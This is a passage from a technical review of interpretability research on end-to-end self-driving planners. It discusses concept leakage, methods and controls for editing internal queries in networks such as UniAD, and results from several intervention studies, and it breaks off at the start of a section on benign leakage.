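Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the reward layer computes its rewards only from the concept values. The claim is correct about the network's connections in the main version of CW-Net. The scene can affect the rewards only through the concept values, and changing those values can change which candidate the planner chooses. This is an advantage over a display on a side branch.

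The claim covers only the choice between candidates. The network that proposes them uses the full scene description and bypasses the concept layer, so if every candidate continued past the pedestrian, no combination of concept values could make the planner stop. Rules outside the planner can also determine what the car finally does, as the cyclist test showed.

Even if a planner does rely on its concept values, those values may also carry information that their names don't describe. Almudévar and colleagues made this point about CBMs in general, and CW-Net's results suggest that it may apply here. The concept values had so many errors that, if they contained only what their names describe, the new reward layer would probably choose noticeably worse paths than the old one. Yet the car drove almost exactly as before. The values probably also carry much of the information that the original reward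 layer used. This is an inference from the reported figures, and Kenny and colleagues did not measure it.

The way the planner chooses a path also suggests that the concept values hold more than labels. All candidate paths at a given moment belong to the same scene. If the concept values held only a label for that scene, every candidate would have the same values and the same reward, and the planner could not rank one above another. Some labels might differ between candidates, since one path may approach a stopped vehicle while another turns away. But to choose among several paths that all approach the vehicle, the reward layer needs finer differences than a yes or no.

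In the printed equations, the reward layer receives the classifier's logits, which are unbounded numbers that a further function converts into percentages. The sigmoid function, a common choice, converts logits of −5 and −10 into 0.7% and 0.005%. A driver would see two values below 1%, while the reward layer would receive two very different numbers.

There are other possible explanations for why driving stays intact when the concepts are weak. A classifier with a low threshold for "yes" produces many false alarms even if it ranks scenes well, so 54% accuracy may understate how much information its values carry about the named concepts. The scenario labels may also be incomplete, so that some correct detections were counted as errors. If most candidate paths in ordinary traffic are similar, a planner can often pick a slightly different one without lowering its score. Replacing each concept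 value with CW-Net's own yes-or-no prediction, as Skirzyński and colleagues did with their robot classifiers, would show whether the planner's choices depend on the finer detail in those values.

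## How should an intervention on an intermediate output be designed?

Replacing one of CW-Net's concept values is easy because each is a single number. A latent query in UniAD has 256 numbers, and the displayed box is only one of the results that output heads compute from them. To move a pedestrian's box one metre back from the kerb, a researcher has to choose a new query, and many different queries decode to the new box.

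A box has seven numbers, and a query has 256. A small edit Δq to the query changes the box by about J·Δq, where J is the 7 × 256 matrix of the box's derivatives. The equation J·Δq = 0 has at least 249 independent solutions, each of which changes the query while leaving the box almost unchanged. A researcher could add any of them to an edit that moves the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's box would end up in about the same place as without it.

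The choice can still affect the plan. Suppose the query also contains cues that she is about to step into the road. An edit could move her box back and leave those cues unchanged, or it could also weaken them, since people who stand further back are less likely to step out. The display would look the same in both cases, but a planner that uses the cues might brake in one and drive on in the other. The first edit tests whether her position matters by itself, while the second tests how the planner would treat a typical pedestrian at the new position. "Move this pedestrian" could mean either, so the researcher has to decide which one to test.

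The edit also has to come early enough to reach the planner. In UniAD, that means changing the pedestrian's query before the motion module uses it, then recomputing the forecasts, the occupancy and the plan. In a test that runs over many frames, the researcher must repeat the edit in each one, because otherwise the detector may find the pedestrian again with a new query.

### Six ways to edit a query

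Deleting the pedestrian's query is the simplest operation. It leaves the other objects' queries and the BEV features unchanged, and a shorter list of objects is a normal input for the network. But deletion removes her position, her history and any leaked information all at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. It also changes the attention on other objects. Attention weights add up to one, so if the pedestrian had a weight of 0.4, deleting her raises every other weight by two thirds. The plan might then change because a parked car now gets more weight. Overwriting her query with zeros keeps the list the same length, but such a vector may never have occurred in training.

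A similar problem arises in models that write out their reasoning before they plan. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) found that two of four such models reacted more to missing or meaningless reasoning text than to reasoning text with a changed meaning.

Replacing a query with one from another scene keeps an object in the list. The network produced the new query, so it is less likely to be nonsense than an artificial vector. However, it also carries information about the lighting, history and surroundings of the other scene, and it may contradict the BEV features, which still come from the original images.

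Swaps are especially useful for detecting leaked information. Suppose a researcher finds many pairs of pedestrians with nearly identical boxes, where one later stepped into the road and the other stayed put. If swapping the queries within each pair consistently changes the plan, the planner is probably using something in the queries that the boxes don't show.

Optimizing a query allows a more precise change. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a method for networks that have no concept layer. It trains a probe to predict concepts from an internal vector, searches for a nearby vector from which the probe predicts the desired concepts, and recomputes the answer. In a driving network, the box head h could take the probe's place. Given a query q and a target box b′, the search would look for the query q′ that minimises

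‖q′ − q‖² + λ · L(h(q′), b′),

where L is the error in the decoded box. A larger λ brings the box closer to its target, and a smaller one keeps the query closer to the original. The other queries and the BEV features stay fixed.

The search only has to produce the desired output from the box head, so it may leave the pedestrian's old position in other parts of the query. If the motion module reads her position from those parts, the display could show her a metre further back while the planner still receives her old position. Researchers can check for this with a separately trained probe that was not used in the search.

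Adding a probe direction avoids the search altogether. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, worked with driving policies that receive the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images. The policies hold 128 numbers for each surrounding vehicle. A linear probe predicts which of 64 squares around the car that vehicle will occupy one to four seconds later. The probe has a weight vector w_l^s for each square l and time s. To shift vehicle o's predicted position toward square l, they changed its vector g_o to

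g_o′ = g_o + (α/|S|) · Σ_s w_l^s,

where |S| is the number of times and α is the strength of the edit. All other vehicles' vectors stay fixed. But a direction that predicts position may also contain whatever tends to go with it, such as speed, and a large α can push the vector outside the range that the network normally produces. The squares are 12.5 m wide, so they suit a car that cuts into the lane better than a pedestrian who steps off a kerb. Jeon and colleagues also read the effect on the plan from another probe, so a change there need not mean that the car would drive differently.

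Steering works on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained one on the query of a planner with a single front camera. They changed the strength z_i of a feature to

z_i′ = max(0, z_i + α·s_i),

where s_i adjusts for the feature's usual scale, and then computed a new query and a new plan. The other features kept their strengths. Trying several values of α lets researchers see whether the plan changes steadily as the feature grows stronger.

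An autoencoder only approximates the original vector, so the rewriting itself may alter the plan. A fair baseline is therefore a query rewritten without changing any feature. A feature's meaning is also uncertain, because nobody chose it in advance. Gagvani and colleagues edited camera images, for instance by adding a pedestrian, and compared each feature's response with that feature's effect on braking. The correlation was weak (r = 0.172). Their planner has only one query, which combines the image with the route and the car's past motion, so a feature found there could represent a decision to brake rather than a pedestrian.

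Adding random noise to a query leaves the rest of the scene unchanged but slightly damages all the information in that query. It can show how sensitive the plan is to the query, but not which information the plan depends on. Noise is most useful as a comparison for the other edits.

### Controls

A plan might change only because the edit broke something. To rule out faults in the procedure, researchers should first reinsert the unedited query the same way they would insert an edited one and confirm that the plan stays the same. Manalu and colleagues run this check with each model's unedited text.

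After the edit, researchers need to decode all the outputs again. The pedestrian's box should have moved by the intended metre, while her class score, the other boxes and the lane lines should be unchanged. If her class has changed from pedestrian to cyclist, a new plan is not evidence that the planner responded to her position.

Random edits of the same size as the intended edit show how much the plan changes when the query changes in no particular way. If the intended edit changes the plan more than each of 99 random ones, the probability of that happening by luck is about 1%. However, random edits can be too easy to beat, because in a query of 256 numbers, a random direction typically has only about a sixteenth of its length along any one direction that affects the plan. A stricter test uses the difference between the queries of two real pedestrians, scaled to the size of the intended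 edit, because the network encounters changes of that kind.

Researchers should also apply the same operation to an irrelevant object, such as a car parked well behind the ego vehicle. If deleting the parked car changes the plan as much as deleting the pedestrian does, the plan is probably reacting to the deletion itself.

Removing the pedestrian's query may not change the plan even if she influences it, because UniAD's planner could still get her position from the BEV features. To prevent this, a researcher could replace the grid cells around her with features from a moment when nobody stood there, then use a probe to check that no trace of her remains in the grid. The researcher should edit the query and the grid separately, then together. Suppose the planned speed is 3 m/s with no edit, 3 m/s with either edit alone, and 8 m/s with both. The planner can then get her position from either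 source, and editing only one would have wrongly suggested that she had no influence.

A red light can similarly hide the pedestrian's influence. If the car would have stopped for the light anyway, removing her changes nothing, even if the planner would have stopped for her at a green light. Tests of her influence therefore work best in scenes where the car has no other reason to slow down.

Researchers should predict the direction of the change before they make the edit. Moving the pedestrian into the road should make the car slow down, and removing her should let it go faster if she was the reason it slowed. Both predictions are needed because a damaged network might slow down after any edit. Jeon and colleagues expected the plan to avoid another vehicle when they moved its predicted position into the car's path, and to become safer or closer to the recorded path when they corrected a wrong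 prediction.

### An edit that keeps the meaning

Written reasoning allows a control that is harder to build for queries. Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of a model's text and measured how far the plan moved. They also paraphrased the same text, which changes its words but not its meaning, and subtracted the paraphrase's effect:

Δ = D(a_changed, a) − D(a_paraphrase, a).

Here *a* is the plan based on the original text, and *D* is the distance between two plans. Without the subtraction, a model that reacts to any change of wording would seem to follow the content of its reasoning. The result was compared with how far the plan moved when the camera images were blanked, to give it a scale.

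The closest equivalent to paraphrasing a query is to make an edit of the same size as the intervention that leaves every decoded output unchanged. This edit could use any of the 249 directions described earlier, except those that alter other outputs. Subtracting its effect on the plan from the intervention's effect would isolate the part of the plan's response associated with the change in the decoded output.

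Unlike a paraphrase, which keeps the whole meaning of a sentence, an edit that preserves the box may erase signs that the pedestrian is about to step out. If the plan changes a lot, the edit may have damaged the query, or the planner may depend on information that the display omits. Researchers should therefore report the effect of this edit separately as well as subtracting it. Swaps between real pedestrians with matching boxes can then help distinguish a damaged query from leakage.

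### Correct values can make the answer worse

Whether an intervention improves the answer is not a reliable test of whether the planner depends on the intermediate output. The planner in the single-concept pedestrian example depended entirely on its concept scores, but it did worse when they were replaced with the true values, because the replacement erased the leaked information about who would step out.

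Correcting only some of the values can also do harm when their errors cancel out. Suppose a network places both the pedestrian and the kerb half a metre too far to the left. The distance between them is right, and so is a plan based on that distance. If a researcher corrects only the pedestrian's position, the distance becomes wrong by half a metre.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

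η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the average task loss after the corrections and R_∅ is the loss without any. The intervention is harmful if η(S) is above zero. They studied CBMs whose predictor receives the concept scores together with some unnamed numbers. An intervention corrects the scores but leaves the unnamed numbers as they were.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposed that leakage should be harmless if the extra numbers contain the task information that the concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that these two conditions do not rule out harm. For any amount of harm, measured as squared error, they can construct a case that satisfies the second condition exactly and the first as closely as desired.

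They then tested bird classifiers with 80 lists of 50 attributes, correcting the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. After ordinary training, correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198. When training also penalised errors made with fully corrected concepts, the same corrections lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss rose above its starting value at some point. A further penalty on harmful single corrections reduced that share to 51.4%.

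The 91.2% figure counts any rise in the loss, however slight, and the largest rise along the way averaged only 0.0054. The result is good evidence that harmful partial corrections are common in these models, but not that they usually do much damage.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that corrections cause harm by creating combinations that were absent from the predictor's training data, in which the corrected scores conflict with the unnamed numbers or with the other scores. Harm was more common when the attribute list left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

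Almost any edit to a driving network's intermediate outputs is partial. A researcher who corrects one pedestrian's query leaves the other queries and the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features unchanged, including any mistakes in them. A worse plan after a correct edit is therefore weak evidence that the planner ignored the pedestrian.

### Leaked information in unusual conditions

An intervention can also fail because it leaves corrupted leaked information in place. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) call this leakage poisoning in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They trained several kinds of concept model on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which corrupts random pixels.

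In a simple CBM, correcting a concept replaces its score with a constant, such as 1 for "present". Once every concept is correct, the predictor receives the same numbers for clean and noisy images, so its accuracy is the same. In a concept embedding model, a correction only selects one of two vectors that the network computed from the noisy image. Even with every concept corrected, these models were much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

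Even before any correction, noise in 5% of the pixels cut the concept embedding model's accuracy from 74.4% to 24.1% on a bird task with only a quarter of the usual attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also built a model that reduces the influence of leaked information when its concept predictions are uncertain, and it reached 29.7% on the same noisy images. With interventions on noisy animal photographs, where the models had only a tenth of the usual attributes, it outperformed the concept embedding model by up to about 48%.

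A query produced at night or in heavy rain might cause the same problem. Correcting the pedestrian's position would leave the rest of her query distorted, so the plan could stay poor even if the planner uses her position.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose that in such cases, a model should be at least as accurate after an intervention as the best possible predictor that knows only the corrected concepts. A driving researcher could approximate that predictor by giving the corrected boxes to a textbook planner like those Look tested. If the textbook planner drives well and the edited network does not, something the edit left unchanged may be interfering with the plan, or the learned planner may be using the corrected boxes poorly.

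### A strong response does not rule out leakage

Some researchers treat a strong response to interventions as a sign of a sound concept layer. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, compare such responses with a concept integrity score (CIS). The score itself involves no interventions. It depends on groups of image filters inside the network and combines two measures:

CIS = √(GC · CC).

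Group coherence (GC) is high when the filters in each group respond mainly to the same concept. Concept coverage (CC) is high when most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group.

A separate intervention test replaced predicted concepts with correct values, and then with deliberately wrong ones. On the bird data, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) trained to keep its filter groups distinct had a CIS of 0.617, compared with 0.500 for a standard CBM and 0.362 for a concept embedding model. The CBM with distinct groups gained more accuracy from correct values than the embedding model did, and lost more from wrong ones.

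Huang and colleagues consider this result consistent with fewer bypasses around the concepts, but they describe it as "responsiveness rather than leakage" and warn against treating it as a direct causal measurement of leakage. Their warning is justified. In the single-concept pedestrian example, the planner responded strongly to the true values because it had relied on leaked information.

The score is also only loosely related to the response. The standard CBM had a lower CIS than the model with distinct groups but gained at least as much from correct values. Its lower accuracy before the intervention (65.3% against 68.7%) may have left it more room to improve. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

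### What each result permits one to infer

An intervention on a driving network can change the decoded output, the plan, both or neither. The inferences in the table apply to the scene tested and assume that the researcher has run the controls.

| | Plan changed | Plan did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Decoded output changed as intended** | The plan depended on the edited vector. If the change went in the predicted direction and exceeded the effect of edits that preserve the output, the plan probably depended on the content shown in that output. | The edit revealed no influence. The planner may not use this content, but it may also have received it through a bypass, had another reason for the same plan, or used a part of the vector that the edit missed. |
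| **Decoded output did not change** | The planner may use information that the display omits. This is more likely if swaps between real queries with matching outputs have the same effect, because an artificial edit may simply have damaged the vector. | If the edit was meant to change the output, it failed and permits no conclusion. If it was meant to change only hidden information, and a probe confirms that it did, the result is weak evidence that the plan did not depend on that information. |

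## Do plans change when intermediate content is changed?

Plans often change when researchers edit a planner's input, sometimes in the expected direction. But few of the experiments include all the controls just described, and most use planners that are simpler than UniAD or that receive information a real car would have to infer.

In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) describe an early test at the Chinese technology company Baidu. They built a network called DriveInsight and ran it in CARLA, a simulator of towns and traffic.

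### Switching off one input at a time

DriveInsight turns images from four cameras and scans from a laser sensor into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features. Its planner receives these features along with separate, readable inputs: a map, nearby obstacles, traffic lights, stop signs, the car's speed and the route. Li and colleagues took the true values for the obstacles and traffic lights from the simulator, whereas a car on a real road would have to detect them. Using true values rules out leakage in those inputs, but the planner can still bypass them by using the BEV features.

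Li and colleagues set one input at a time to zero and measured the driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a factor that falls with every collision or traffic violation. The unedited network's score matches their result on 32 routes, each 70 metres long.

| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed | Violation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26% | 0.96 |
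| Route command | 96.61 | 99.11% | 0.97 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25% | 0.95 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 | 98.43% | 0.95 |
| Map | 94.55 | 99.78% | 0.94 |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36% | 0.93 |
| BEV features | 51.66 | 80.82% | 0.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60% | 0.68 |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47% | 0.69 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 | 29.03% | 0.64 |

Removing the map or the obstacles lowered the score by less than one point. Removing the route command raised it by 1.3 points, so differences of about that size may be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the map, obstacles, stop signs and command are insignificant for the final plan. However, the result shows only that the planner performs about as well when any one of them is removed. The BEV features also contain information about the road and the objects on it, so the planner could get much of the same information from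 them.

Li and colleagues also calculated how strongly the waypoints respond to small changes in each input. The response to the obstacle input grew when an obstacle appeared in front of the car, so the planner made some use of this input when it was available. When they randomly masked parts of the BEV features, the car became more likely to hit obstacles, even though the planner still received the obstacles' true positions. The BEV features could thus make up for missing obstacle data, but the true positions were not enough to compensate fully for masked features. Removing the obstacles from both sources at once would test this explanation directly, but Li and colleagues do not report doing this.

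Training may have encouraged this redundancy. To discourage shortcuts, Li and colleagues randomly masked some inputs during training, so the network was trained to drive with incomplete information. A network trained without masking might have done much worse when it lost the obstacle input.

Removing the traffic lights, by contrast, cut the score almost in half, about as much as removing all the BEV features. The cameras also recorded the lights, and the waypoints responded to the parts of the front image where lights appeared, but this was evidently not enough to replace the missing input. One likely reason is that the planner usually received the correct state of the light during training, so learning to recognise the colour in the image would have helped it little. If so, the dependence comes from how Li and colleagues trained the network, and a planner that had to rely on its cameras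 during training might have learned to recognise the colour.

### A red light in the input and a green one in the image

The planner may treat a zero as "no traffic light here" or as an unfamiliar value. Replacing one normal value with another avoids this ambiguity. When Li and colleagues changed only the planner's traffic-light input from green to red, the car slowed down and braked before the stop line, even though the cameras still recorded a green light.

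This is the clearest evidence in Li and colleagues' study that a plan depended on a named concept. The car did what a driver would do at a red light, and in the right place, which would be unlikely if the edit had merely damaged the network. But they describe the result in words, without saying how many times they tried the edit or how often it worked. If the car at the crossing had been running DriveInsight, an investigator could have made the opposite edit, from red to green, to test whether the car was slowing for the light.

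Zeroing a route input can have a very different effect from replacing it. DriveInsight receives a detailed route, with a point every metre, and a more distant target point. Setting either to zero severely reduced the driving score. But when Li and colleagues replaced only one with a different route or target, the car's behaviour hardly changed. When they replaced both, the car followed the new directions, even against the traffic or towards the edge of the road.

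Each route input can therefore compensate for a false value in the other, so replacing only one would have understated their influence. The zeros may have done more damage because they were unusual. They may also have had an unintended meaning, since a target at zero distance could mean that the car has already arrived.

Editing the car's speed input had a more specific effect. With the input fixed at zero, the planned waypoints were close together and the car crept forward as if it were just setting off. With the input fixed at 10 m/s, the car accelerated but still avoided obstacles. The rest of its driving remained sensible, so the edit probably changed the planner's information about speed without disrupting everything else.

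### Noise between UniAD's modules

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also disturbed UniAD's internal vectors in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, but their aim was to make driving networks more resistant to deliberate attacks. During training, they added noise at the inputs of UniAD's tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning modules. They chose the noise by searching for small changes that would increase the network's total error as much as possible.

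On nuScenes, networks trained this way reportedly withstood attacks 5 to 10% better than networks trained with other defences. The method relies on UniAD's modules being sensitive to changes in the vectors they receive. But this sensitivity, like any response to noise, doesn't show which information the planner uses. The total error also includes mistakes in detection and mapping, so noise can increase it without changing the planned path.

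### Moving another vehicle's predicted position

Jeon and colleagues aimed their edits at one named quantity, the position of another vehicle over the next four seconds. To change it, they added the weights of a linear probe to that vehicle's internal vector. They tested three models based on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset:

- a behaviour-cloning policy, which learned to copy human drivers
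- a reinforcement-learning policy, which learned by trial and error in a simulator
- SMART, which predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. It has no ego vehicle, so Jeon and colleagues chose one vehicle for this role and edited the vector of its nearest neighbour.

All three models receive lists of objects and map data instead of camera images, so the experiment does not involve detection. The data for the first two models also excluded scenes with traffic lights, so a red light could not have hidden the influence of another vehicle.

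In the adaptiveness test, Jeon and colleagues changed where another vehicle seemed to be heading and checked whether the ego vehicle's plan adapted. For example, they moved the other vehicle into the ego vehicle's path or made a vehicle in front go faster. In the recovery test, they corrected a wrong prediction and checked whether the plan improved. They began with 100 scenes per model and removed unsuitable ones, such as scenes with only one vehicle. The table gives the number of cases in which the plan changed as intended.

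| Model | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The totals are similar, at 61 to 64%, but the models differed in which changes they made. The behaviour-cloning policy changed its route in 20 of 23 cases and slowed down in 4 of 5, but it sped up in only 4 of 15. This makes its result harder to interpret, because an edit that simply damaged the policy might also make it swerve or slow down. The reinforcement-learning policy sped up in 11 of 16 cases, which is better evidence that it responded to the other vehicle's new position. It changed its route less reliably, in 12 of 21 cases.

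In some of the failures, Jeon and colleagues made the vehicle in front move faster, but the behaviour-cloning policy's plan stayed in the same grid square. Part of the problem may be that the squares are 12.5 m wide. A car that drives 2 m/s faster is only 8 m further along after four seconds, so it could still be in the same square. In two of the SMART failures, the plan changed but went the wrong way after the researchers corrected the other vehicle's position.

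### Plans that no car drove

The plan in these results is a probe's prediction. The behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies choose one small movement at a time and don't output a path for the next four seconds, so Jeon and colleagues trained another probe to predict the ego vehicle's future position from the policy's internal vectors. A change in this prediction is evidence that editing one vehicle's vector affected the representation of the ego vehicle's future. They do not report running the edited policies in the simulator they used for other tests, which would have shown whether the car also drove differently.

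Nor is it an independent check that the first probe predicts the other vehicle's new position after the edit. Take an edit for a single moment in time. If the probe has weights w for a square and the vehicle's vector is g, adding αw to the vector raises the probe's score for that square from w·g to

w·g + α‖w‖².

A large enough α will make the probe predict the chosen square, regardless of how the policy uses the vector. The probe was also weak in the behaviour-cloning policy, so its weights may be an imprecise guide to how that policy represents another vehicle's future. Its F1 score, averaged over the squares, was below 0.1, compared with more than 0.5 for the probe that predicts the ego vehicle's position.

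Jeon and colleagues show only a few examples of random edits, in which they moved a vehicle to a randomly chosen square. In two of them, the plan stayed the same, and in another it turned into a zigzag. They don't report how often random edits changed the plan overall. If random edits changed it in 10% of cases, a success rate above 60% would be strong evidence that the content of the prediction matters. If they changed it in 55%, most of the effect could come from disturbing the vector.

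These random squares would not be a perfect control either, because some would put the other vehicle in the ego vehicle's path, where the plan should change. A researcher would need to count those cases separately.

The results are still good evidence that information about other vehicles can influence the ego vehicle's plan in all three models. However, the edit may have changed more than the predicted position, and the effect may be smaller in actual driving. Jeon and colleagues also found cases in which the ego plan stayed close to the recorded path even though the prediction for the other vehicle was wrong. A car could therefore drive well while displaying a wrong forecast, because its plan did not depend on that forecast.

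### When the other vehicles disappear

In a separate experiment, Jeon and colleagues did let their policies drive. They removed a random share of the other vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes and measured how often the car left the road and how far it got towards its goal. With no other vehicles in the scene, both policies tested left the road more often and made less progress, even though an empty road should make driving easier. The effect was smaller in policies trained on more data.

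Jeon and colleagues attribute this to a lack of solo driving in the training data. They examined the 100 scenes with the largest difference in performance and show one in detail. In that scene, the car driving alone crashed after about four seconds, and the probe then stopped predicting a path to the goal. With traffic, the car crashed after about six seconds, but the predicted path returned to the correct one. Other vehicles may also have helped the policy stay on the road, since they usually drive in a lane.

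If deleting the pedestrian at the kerb from a planner's inputs changes the plan, the planner may have been responding to her, or the scene may now contain fewer road users than is typical of the planner's training data. Repeating the test with an irrelevant object as a control would help to separate these explanations.

A correct prediction can also have less influence if it comes late. Jeon and colleagues used their probe on runs that ended in a collision to track when the policy's vectors began to indicate a vehicle near the car. In the behaviour-cloning policy, the signal was weak and spread out until the last second before impact. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely for a detailed comparison.

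A correct box or forecast in the final second may thus come too late to affect the plan. But Jeon and colleagues compared these moments with the average over all driving, not with similar encounters that ended safely. The signal might also come late in the safe encounters, so we can't tell whether an earlier prediction would have prevented the crashes.

### Removing features before a path is scored

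Two studies from 2026 edited planners that do use cameras. Both used sparse autoencoders, but they intervened at different points.

*Driving the Wrong Way* examines GTRS, a planner that chooses among many candidate paths. GTRS computes a vector for each candidate, and separate output heads use it to estimate how well the path would avoid collisions, stay on the road, obey traffic lights and make progress. The researchers placed their autoencoder just before these heads, so an edit there can change which path GTRS chooses but not which paths are available.

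The researchers first replaced individual features with their average values and measured the effect on each head. Features that are active when a car is ahead affected every head, including the traffic-light head. They think the network has learned to associate a car close in front with a junction or a red light. For candidate paths that would probably hit the car ahead, the same features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores, as one would hope.

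The traffic-light result is relevant to any planner with separately named scores. A vehicle in front could lower the traffic-light score, so a passenger who saw a low score as the car slowed near the crossing might wrongly assume that the network had detected a red light.

The researchers then set three features to zero in every scene. They chose one because it negatively influenced several heads, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. On NAVSIM, the overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, and the score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, but the progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. In the examples shown, GTRS replaced risky, fast paths with more moderate ones that stayed in the lane.

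The edit clearly changed which paths GTRS chose, but it is less clear why. The researchers selected the features for their effect on the scores and did not identify what they represent in the scene. They also do not report the effect of removing three random features, which might also make the planner more cautious, and greater caution seems to raise scores on this benchmark.

Their tests of different autoencoders show why this control is needed. GTRS scored 0.524 without an autoencoder. With each of five versions of the same type of autoencoder inserted and no features edited, it scored between 0.418 and 0.552. The version that scored 0.418 still reproduced the vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Small reconstruction errors can therefore change the score by about as much as removing the three features did.

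### Strengthening features in a single query

Gagvani and colleagues edited an earlier stage of their planner, SMTS. The planner uses one query of 384 numbers both to generate 50 candidate paths and to choose among them. Editing this query can therefore create new paths as well as change which one is chosen.

Most of the information in the query is about the car itself. When Gagvani and colleagues combined the same images with different routes and past motions, these two inputs accounted for 67% of the variation in the query's features. The image accounted for 14% on its own and another 19% in combination with the route and past motion.

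Each of the 340 features that were active in at least one scene was tested. Each feature was strengthened in three steps in the scenes where it was most active, and the new path was compared with the path from a rewritten but otherwise unedited query. Strengthening the feature with the most reliable effect on braking increased braking by 0.7 standard deviations on average, and braking rose with the size of the edit in every scene tested. Strengthening another feature moved the end of the path sideways in 95% of scenes.

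These are the best results from a large number of features, so they show that some features can steer the plan, but they don't show that a typical one can. A feature's effect was also hard to predict from the scenes in which it normally occurs. For example, the strongest braking feature belongs to a group mainly active when the car is driving fast and straight ahead. Across features, a feature's usual relationship with braking predicted the direction of its steering effect 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For path curvature, the usual relationship predicted the direction only 40% of the time.

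Gagvani and colleagues also edited the camera images while keeping the route and past motion fixed. In one example, turning a green light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign to another image shortened the planned path. These examples show that visible objects can affect the plan, but not which internal features are responsible.

The comparison mentioned earlier tests whether each feature's response to an image edit matches its effect on braking, for edits that should make the car stop. The direction matched in 61% of cases, and the correlation was weak, accounting for only about 3% of the variation. Many features that responded to a new pedestrian or a red light therefore had little effect on braking or affected it in the wrong direction.

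Some of the mismatch may come from faulty image edits. In one image, the editing program added an oddly placed stop sign, distorted the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it put a pedestrian on a pavement away from the car's path, where there was no reason to brake. But some clear edits also had weak effects, such as a plainly visible stop sign that shortened the path only slightly. All these tests were open-loop, and Gagvani and colleagues do not report steering in random directions.

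### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies edits an object query in a camera-based planner and then checks both the box decoded from that query and the path the car drives. Li and colleagues let their edited network drive, but they edited true values from a simulator. Jeon and colleagues edited the vector of an individual vehicle, but their models had no cameras and they did not let the edited policies drive. The two autoencoder studies edited camera-based planners, but each vector they edited represents a candidate path or the car's whole situation, so it had no pedestrian or vehicle box to decode.

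The missing experiment seems feasible, because UniAD has the necessary queries and box head, and Look has already run UniAD in closed loop. Until someone does the experiment, we have no direct evidence of whether a planner like UniAD slows for the pedestrian at the kerb because of the query from which her box is decoded.

| Model | Content edited | Outcome measured | Controls | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
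| DriveInsight | True map, obstacles, traffic lights, speed and route; BEV features | Driving in CARLA | Unedited network; two route inputs edited separately and together | Little change without map or obstacles; score almost halved without traffic lights; car braked when green became red |
| UniAD | Noise at the inputs of five modules during training | Resistance to attacks | Other defensive training methods | Better resistance; no test of a named concept |
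| Behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning, SMART | Another vehicle's predicted position | Ego plan predicted by a probe | Random positions, in examples only | Plan changed as intended in 61–64% of cases |
| Two object-list policies | Other vehicles removed from the scene | Driving in a simulator | Different shares of vehicles removed | Worse driving when the car was alone |
| GTRS | Three features of each candidate path's vector | NAVSIM score of the chosen path | Autoencoder without edits; no random features | Safer paths with less progress |
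| SMTS | Single features of its one query | Planned path, open loop | Rewritten query without edits; no random directions | Some features steered the plan; weak match with responses to image edits |

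## Is leakage a fault, and can it be controlled?

Suppose the missing experiment found that UniAD slows for the pedestrian partly because her query contains signs, absent from her box, that she is about to step out. Designers would then have to decide whether to remove that information, keep it, or move it somewhere easier to inspect. CBM researchers disagree about which is best.

### The case against leakage

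The most common objection is that leakage makes explanations incomplete. Someone who sees only "pedestrian present" can't tell why the planner brakes at a score of 0.95 but not at 0.75. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage makes it misleading to explain the model's final answer by its named concepts, and that the obvious countermeasures don't fully prevent leakage.

Leakage can also make interventions unreliable, because a correction may overwrite leaked information along with the concept. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports that predictors trained on concept probabilities give better answers than those trained on true concept values, but that the concepts become less accurate and interventions less useful. In tests by Almudévar and colleagues, correcting several concepts sometimes increased an ordinary CBM's error.

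Finally, leakage may hide shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but aren't a good reason for it. Suppose drivers in the training data slowed at the crossing because of roadworks that have since ended. An encoder could record which crossing it is in the pedestrian's query, and the car would keep slowing there while the display showed an ordinary box. A strict concept layer leaves less room for such information, although concept scores can also depend on the wrong part of an image.

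### Benign leakage

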